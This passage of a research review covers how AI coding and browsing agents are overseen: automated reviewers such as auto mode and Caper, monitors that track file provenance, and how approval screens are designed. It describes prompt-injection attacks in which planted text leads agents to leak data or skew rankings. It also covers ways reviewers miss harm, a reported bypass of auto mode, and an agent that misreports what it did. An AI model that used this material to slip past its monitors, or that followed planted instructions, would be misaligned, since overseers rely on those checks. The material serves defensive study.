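The reviewer also did poorly on the 160 actions it received. It caught 29.7 percent of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks it barely distinguished between them. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. They also tested the system before Anthropic made the changes that followed Apollo's work.

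*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested auto mode's design with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, so its figures don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Of 682 programming tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, 14.8 percent ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no reviewer. The benefit is uncertain because the uncertainty intervals overlap and the runs with no reviewer took place outside Claude Code.

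The researchers also built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9 percent of the harmful tasks and 3.9 percent of the harmless ones, and 62.7 percent of the harmful tasks ended in damage. A stricter reviewer that judged only the words of the command still couldn't tell the harmful tasks from the harmless ones, because the commands were identical.

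Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection, then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer inside Claude Code, the share of tasks ending in harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on the general set and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the hidden-harm set. Caper blocked 2.0 percent of the harmless twins.

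In one task, a user asked the agent to update a database with a standard command, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode let it run. Under Caper, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update the user wanted.

Caper works only for effects that software can undo. An email or a payment can't go out as a trial run, so the system has to hold such actions back and report the attempt. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks that favor it, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to it. They also left out Auto-review because in its default setting it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and most of the harm in their tasks happened inside it.

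### Relying on a model to check a model

An automated reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker can try to mislead it. OpenAI's own testers found cases in which Auto-review approved commands it shouldn't have, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees. They also don't claim that it protects against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, since such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox.

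Defenders reply that an attacker has to get past both the agent and the reviewer, and that auto mode's reviewer never reads the planted text. They add that the automated reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers refused. This is a strong reply for people who have switched prompts off or approve them without reading. It is weaker for people who read every request carefully, and Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for them.

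Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it failed to block 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and asks for more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to bypass auto mode, and agreed with him that unattended agents belong in a sandbox with restricted network access.

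A more common weakness is that the reviewer treats a loosely related instruction as permission. This happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, even though the reviewer had identified the danger. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

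Users can reduce these mistakes by naming the files, accounts and limits they have in mind. But they won't foresee everything on long jobs, so the reviewer still has to guess what they meant. Apollo Research describes the difficulty of getting informed consent without interrupting work that may last hours or days.

Most of the favorable evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic and OpenAI produced their own error rates, Trajectory Labs worked for Anthropic, and Apollo Research sells a monitoring product and wants to run more of these tests for AI developers. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17 percent figure. An organization can also run its own test by giving the reviewer matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests from its own work. This is much easier than testing people, because a model doesn't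 remember earlier tests or tire during a long one. The organization should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the reviewer, since a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### How the default changed in 2026

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a preview on the Team plan, and an administrator had to enable it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). OpenAI released Auto-review in April as an alternative to manual approval and full access.

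On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It left the choice to Enterprise customers and to those who connect through its API or a cloud provider. In late October, it said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. The tests in the August article covered only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer judges other kinds of work.

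According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code from version 2.1.283, on every plan. The version numbers in Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) place that release between 26 August and 12 November.

A software update may therefore make a company's security policy inaccurate if the policy assumes that developers approve each command. Administrators can set a fixed default for everyone or turn auto mode off, and they should check which mode new sessions start in.

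### What stays with people

In both its March and August articles, Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The March article says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such changes. The software partly enforces this advice. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of responsibility in AI-assisted programming, reports that auto mode blocks the agent from merging unapproved code, approving its own code changes and updating live systems.

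Some requests go to a person even in auto mode, including certain deletions of critical folders and any use of a tool that the organization has set to require approval. For actions that should never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks the action before the automated reviewer considers it. A rule in the reviewer's instructions is weaker, because a single developer can override it by adding an exception.

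Before an agent starts, people also have to decide what it can access. Soldani warns that a scheduled Claude Code job may run with every credential connected to the account while an automated reviewer approves its actions. If the job only needs to read a calendar, the user should disconnect email and payment accounts first. OpenAI similarly advises organizations to adjust the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

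In OpenAI's example, the user would see 3 requests out of 10,000 actions, so she is unlikely to approve them out of habit. But each would arrive after a refusal, perhaps hours into a job she hasn't been following, and she would have to work out what the agent was doing before deciding.

Automated review suits actions whose effects software can observe, such as deleting a file or sending a message to a new address. It doesn't judge whether advice is sound. If planted text has moved a weaker applicant into a recruiter's top three, an automated reviewer will still find that the proposed interview invitations match her instruction. A reviewer like auto mode's never reads the résumés. One like Auto-review's could read them, but its task is to decide whether sending the invitations is safe and authorized, so the recruiter still has to check the ranking herself.

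## Designing the approval request

Requests that still reach a person after sandboxing, narrow permissions and automated review tend to be harder to judge, so their design matters more. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an approval prompt that reads only "allow this action?" turns the reviewer into a confused deputy, because she can't see what authority she is lending.

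### A permitted step that breaks the user's limit

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, opens with a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

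Every detail of that request is acceptable on its own. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem appears only when someone compares the file's contents with the user's original limit. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

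A reviewer who opened report.csv would notice the raw rows if she remembered the limit. But if the agent had copied the rows into a shared folder and then asked to give the auditor access to that folder, the reviewer would have to know what the agent had put there several steps earlier.

### Four rules for the request

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four rules:

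- **Restate the user's limits.** The screen quotes the original instruction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action from a trusted record.** The tool, file and recipient come from software that records what the agent does. The software checks again if any of these details change after the review.
- **State the combined consequence.** A short statement above the buttons connects the pending action with the earlier steps. In the example, it explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the approved auditor.
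- **Link each claim to its evidence.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows where evidence is missing.

Untrusted text can also affect the wording of a request, which is why the record must come from outside the agent.

The reviewer has to work out that the transfer breaks the user's limit, because the consequence statement doesn't include this judgment. Comparing the statement with the quoted instruction is much easier than searching a log for the step that matters.

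The first rule works only if the user set a limit. If she had written "send the auditor what he needs", there would be nothing useful to quote on the screen. A good time to ask for limits is at the start of the job, when she may also be approving a plan.

The recheck in the second rule catches changes made after she approves an action and before it runs. If the software ties her approval only to the name report.csv, the agent could change the file's contents afterward and still send it. Tying the approval to the exact contents prevents this, because any change cancels the approval.

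### The experiment with four screens

To test the rules, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer answered 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and came after as many as 12 earlier steps.

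| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| User's limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| The same facts, arranged by the four rules | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

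From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose from 45.0 to 75.8 percent, and the false block rate rose from 8.3 to 14.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points, and 22.5 of those points came before the researchers used their four rules to arrange anything.

The log and the final screen contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the arrangement. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the final screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may therefore not have reduced unsafe approvals. There is somewhat better evidence that it saved time, about 5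 seconds per decision, although the interval for that estimate nearly reaches zero.

The final screen didn't help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the final screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

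Half of the requests were harmful and each person answered only 12, so the study doesn't test approval fatigue or the difficulty of noticing rare attacks. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command during a longer session, approved it 86 percent of the time. The tasks were different, but an organization shouldn't expect its own staff to match the study's 24 percent.

The extra information also has drawbacks when harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the study's rates hold, the final screen would catch about three more harmful requests than the short description. It would also cause about 58 more false blocks and, at the median review times, take the reviewer an extra 4.7 hours. That tradeoff is worthwhile if each harmful request is a large payment, but not if it is a misplaced calendar entry. The final screen therefore suits the serious, hard-to-undo actions that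 an organization has already decided to send to a person.

### Testing the monitor that supplies the evidence

The volunteers saw consequence statements that were correct. In a working system, software has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks where every file came from:

history of a new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ history of input 2 ∪ … ∪ history of input k

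Under the formula, a new file's history includes the history of everything the agent used to write it, even if the agent copied only part of an input. This keeps sensitive sources in the record. But a legitimate file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, so the monitor must consider how the agent produced the file. It then compares the effect of the pending action with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

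The researchers tested the monitor on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions (89.2 percent), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It wrongly flagged 5 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for 2. It did better on local violations (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80). The 120 harmful actions were variations on only 24 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate attacks.

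The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are far behind today's best. In 120 runs with planted attacks, the agent carried out a harmful action in 6 runs, down from 52, with the Llama model and in 7, down from 58, with the Qwen model. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

These results suggest that software should enforce a clear limit itself. If the monitor flags 89.2 percent of violations and a reviewer refuses 75.8 percent of the ones it explains to her, the two together stop about 68 percent, plus any she catches without an explanation. Automatically blocking whatever the monitor flags would stop about 89 percent. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the researchers' suggestion that people should handle the cases the monitor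 can't settle. The request would then state what evidence is missing, such as a file whose origin the recorder didn't capture.

The monitor depends on complete records and on the user's limits. When the researchers hid some of the agent's activity, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86.2 to 63.8 percent. Blocking every "unknown" under those conditions left only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks completed. When they removed the comparison with the user's limits, detection fell to 37.5 percent and false alarms rose from 4.2 to 12.5 percent. Generic warnings about sensitive files are therefore a poor substitute for the limit the user set.

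A confident but wrong consequence statement could also create the automation bias that the screen is supposed to reduce. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this and call for a study that shows people deliberately faulty statements. An organization could include such statements in its own seeded tests.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

Reviewers also have to judge finished work, and a display can make checking that work easier without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology company, and most or all had used agents before.

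In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's plan, its account of each action and its screenshots. Participants and the agent together reached 31 results, and 16 were wrong. Most of the errors came from a question about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, where 10 of 12 results were wrong. In six of those attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent reported adding three items to a food order when it had added two, and the participant believed it.

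The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. A flowchart showed the main steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged three answers with each type of summary, and two of the three answers were wrong.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
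|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 57.1% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 52.2% | 62.9% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65.2% | 77.1% | 8.7 min |

Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong line there.

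In the third study, the researchers added the specification to Magentic-UI's original display and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display (37 of 48 judgments) and 72.9 percent with the original (35 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers, none of which participants rejected with the new display.

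When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a scale of 1 to 7 was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the other. There were only 11 such mistakes per display, and the interval for the effect barely excludes zero. The interval for the time saving includes zero. Still, saving time doesn't justify a display that leaves people wrong just as often but more certain, because a confident reviewer won't ask a colleague, as a doubtful one might.

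The new display's green check marks beside completed requirements may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues' second rule would require check marks to be based on a separate record of what the agent did.

Participants valued the list of assumptions, which could be useful in approval requests. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which changed the price. A request to pay an invoice could state that the agent assumed the bank account in the latest email was the right one.

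### Explanations and the cost of checking

Many products attach an explanation to each recommendation to help people spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so following it every time was not the best strategy. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a short argument.

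Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time without explanations and 88 percent with highlights supporting the AI's answer. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains on correct answers and the losses on incorrect ones roughly canceled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because the highlights helped people when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by people instead of software made no significant difference either.

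Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the original task. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time.

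- **Task difficulty:** Highlighting the AI's proposed path didn't reduce acceptance of wrong answers in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes it did, because following a marked path was much easier than solving the maze.
- **Form of the explanation:** A written path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace it themselves.
- **Visibility of the error:** When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, participants never accepted the wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version.
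- **Reward:** Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

An explanation is worth including in an approval request if it helps the reviewer check the request quickly. A reviewer can take a few seconds to compare two bank account numbers shown side by side, one from the request and one from the company's supplier records, whereas a paragraph on why the payment is appropriate takes effort to evaluate. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that an interrupting alert helped most where participants could easily find the fault.

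In the maze experiments, the AI's wrong paths visibly crossed a wall, so an honest explanation exposed the mistake. But an attacker can write a supplier's email that gives a consistent reason for a new account number. The approval request therefore has to compare the new number with something the sender can't change, such as the account number already on file.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

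A designer can also try to make people think before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants had to decide on their own first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice or had to click a button to see it. The experiment also included designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately, for comparison.

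When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants using the ordinary designs followed it 64 percent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 percent. With the three designs that encouraged thinking, they followed it 48 percent of the time and picked the right one 27 percent. People without AI picked the right one 49 percent of the time on the same questions.

Across all questions, however, the two types of design produced nearly the same accuracy (56 and 57 percent for picking the ingredient). The AI was usually right, so the designs probably also made people reject some good advice, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

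*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, calls deciding first the best-studied structural remedy for overreliance and adds that people prefer designs without it. The dislike in Buçinca and colleagues' data was fairly mild. Participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with the three designs and 3.78 with the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance, though they did find the three designs more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose an approval screen by satisfaction scores.

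People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 percent. The rise for other participants, from 3 to 6 percent, could be due to chance. An organization should check whether a new screen helps all its reviewers or mainly those already inclined to think carefully.

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation may still switch to it, as the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment often did. But the record shows which decisions the reviewer changed, so a second person can check them.

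Before an agent starts work, a reviewer can set limits on its actions, such as "totals only" or "no payment above $500", even though she usually doesn't know in advance which actions she would choose. When the approval request later quotes those limits, she can compare the action with what she decided before the agent, or anyone who had influenced it, could change her mind.

### Asking reviewers to state their reasons

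Mitchell and colleagues propose adding short questions, which they call reasoning probes, to important approvals. Their examples are "what evidence would change your mind?" and "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that requests offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

Mitchell and colleagues make these proposals in a position paper that reports no experiment, and they call for researchers to evaluate such measures. They cite earlier work on similar questions in AI-assisted search, but that work doesn't show how the questions affect a reviewer's catch rate. Requiring reviewers to give reasons may also produce little thought, since most participants in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study simply repeated the agent's arguments.

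Asking reviewers what evidence would change their decision might work better than asking generally for their reasons, because the agent's explanation is less likely to contain the answer. The reviewer of a supplier payment could write "a call to the supplier saying the account hasn't changed", and would then know whom to call. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* similarly asks whether the work an agent hands back includes its "reversal condition", the finding that would overturn it.

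An organization could test the idea by adding the question to a random half of its seeded requests and comparing catch rates and false block rates. It should also read the answers. If reviewers start pasting the same sentence into every box, they are answering by habit, and the organization should keep the question for rare cases or drop it.

### Rankings, diagnoses and other advice

Hossain and colleagues tested their rules only on actions, so applying them to advice is reasonable but has no direct evidence behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgment among the things a reviewer needs. She has no such basis for judging a recommendation if all she has is the assistant's own summary.

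In the supplier example, a manager asks an assistant to compare three invoices, and planted text makes it leave out one supplier's late fee. The approval screen could first repeat what she asked for, such as the lowest total cost including fees. It could then show the passages on price, delivery and late fees from all three invoices in the same order. If the software found no passage on late fees for one supplier, the screen should show "none found" and link to the whole invoice, so that she doesn't mistake a missing passage for a fee of zero.

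The assistant that wrote the recommendation shouldn't choose the passages shown to the reviewer, because the planted text may have influenced it. Ordinary software can find some of them, such as a date or a total in a fixed place on a form. Where an AI model has to search, it should handle each document separately. The screen should also show passages that favor the second-best option. In Bansal and colleagues' data, when the AI was less certain, people were less inclined to follow it if they also saw the case for an alternative, although their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

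The reviewer also needs an assessment made without the suspect document. For a diagnosis, the software could run the assistant once on the whole file and once without a letter from outside the hospital. If both runs give the same diagnosis, the letter made little difference. If they disagree, the doctor should see both results and the passage in the letter that seems to explain the change.

An answer can change for reasons other than manipulation. The letter may contain a genuine test result that ought to change the diagnosis, and the doctor can call the laboratory to confirm it. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the software should run each version several times before reporting a difference. The comparison can also miss manipulation. If one company has planted the same claim on five websites, removing a single page may not change the answer, so the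 software should remove all the pages from that source together.

When nobody knows which document is suspect, the software can rerun the request with each one left out in turn. With 12 documents this means 12 extra runs, which cost little compared with a specialist's time but may be too slow for everyday questions. A filter can reduce the number of documents to test by flagging the likely ones. The reviewer then needs to see a flagged document only if removing it changes the advice, which would spare her many of the filter's false alarms.

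Résumés need a different method, because leaving out an applicant's résumé also removes the applicant. The software can still check whether one résumé changed the order of the others. To check the applicant's own position, it can also sort the applicants by years of experience, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' pattern allows, and link each figure to its line in the résumé. In the earlier example, the recruiter would see the five-year applicant second on the assistant's list but below the ten-year applicant when sorted by experience. She may still prefer the five-year applicant for other reasons, but she would know which two résumés to open.

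Ordinary software can check some AI advice without a second AI assessment. In Li and colleagues' medical task, the assistant reported a dangerously high score on a depression questionnaire. Software can add up the patient's answers, and the approval screen can show that total next to the assistant's. If the two totals differ, the doctor can see the discrepancy and doesn't need a general warning that AI can make mistakes.
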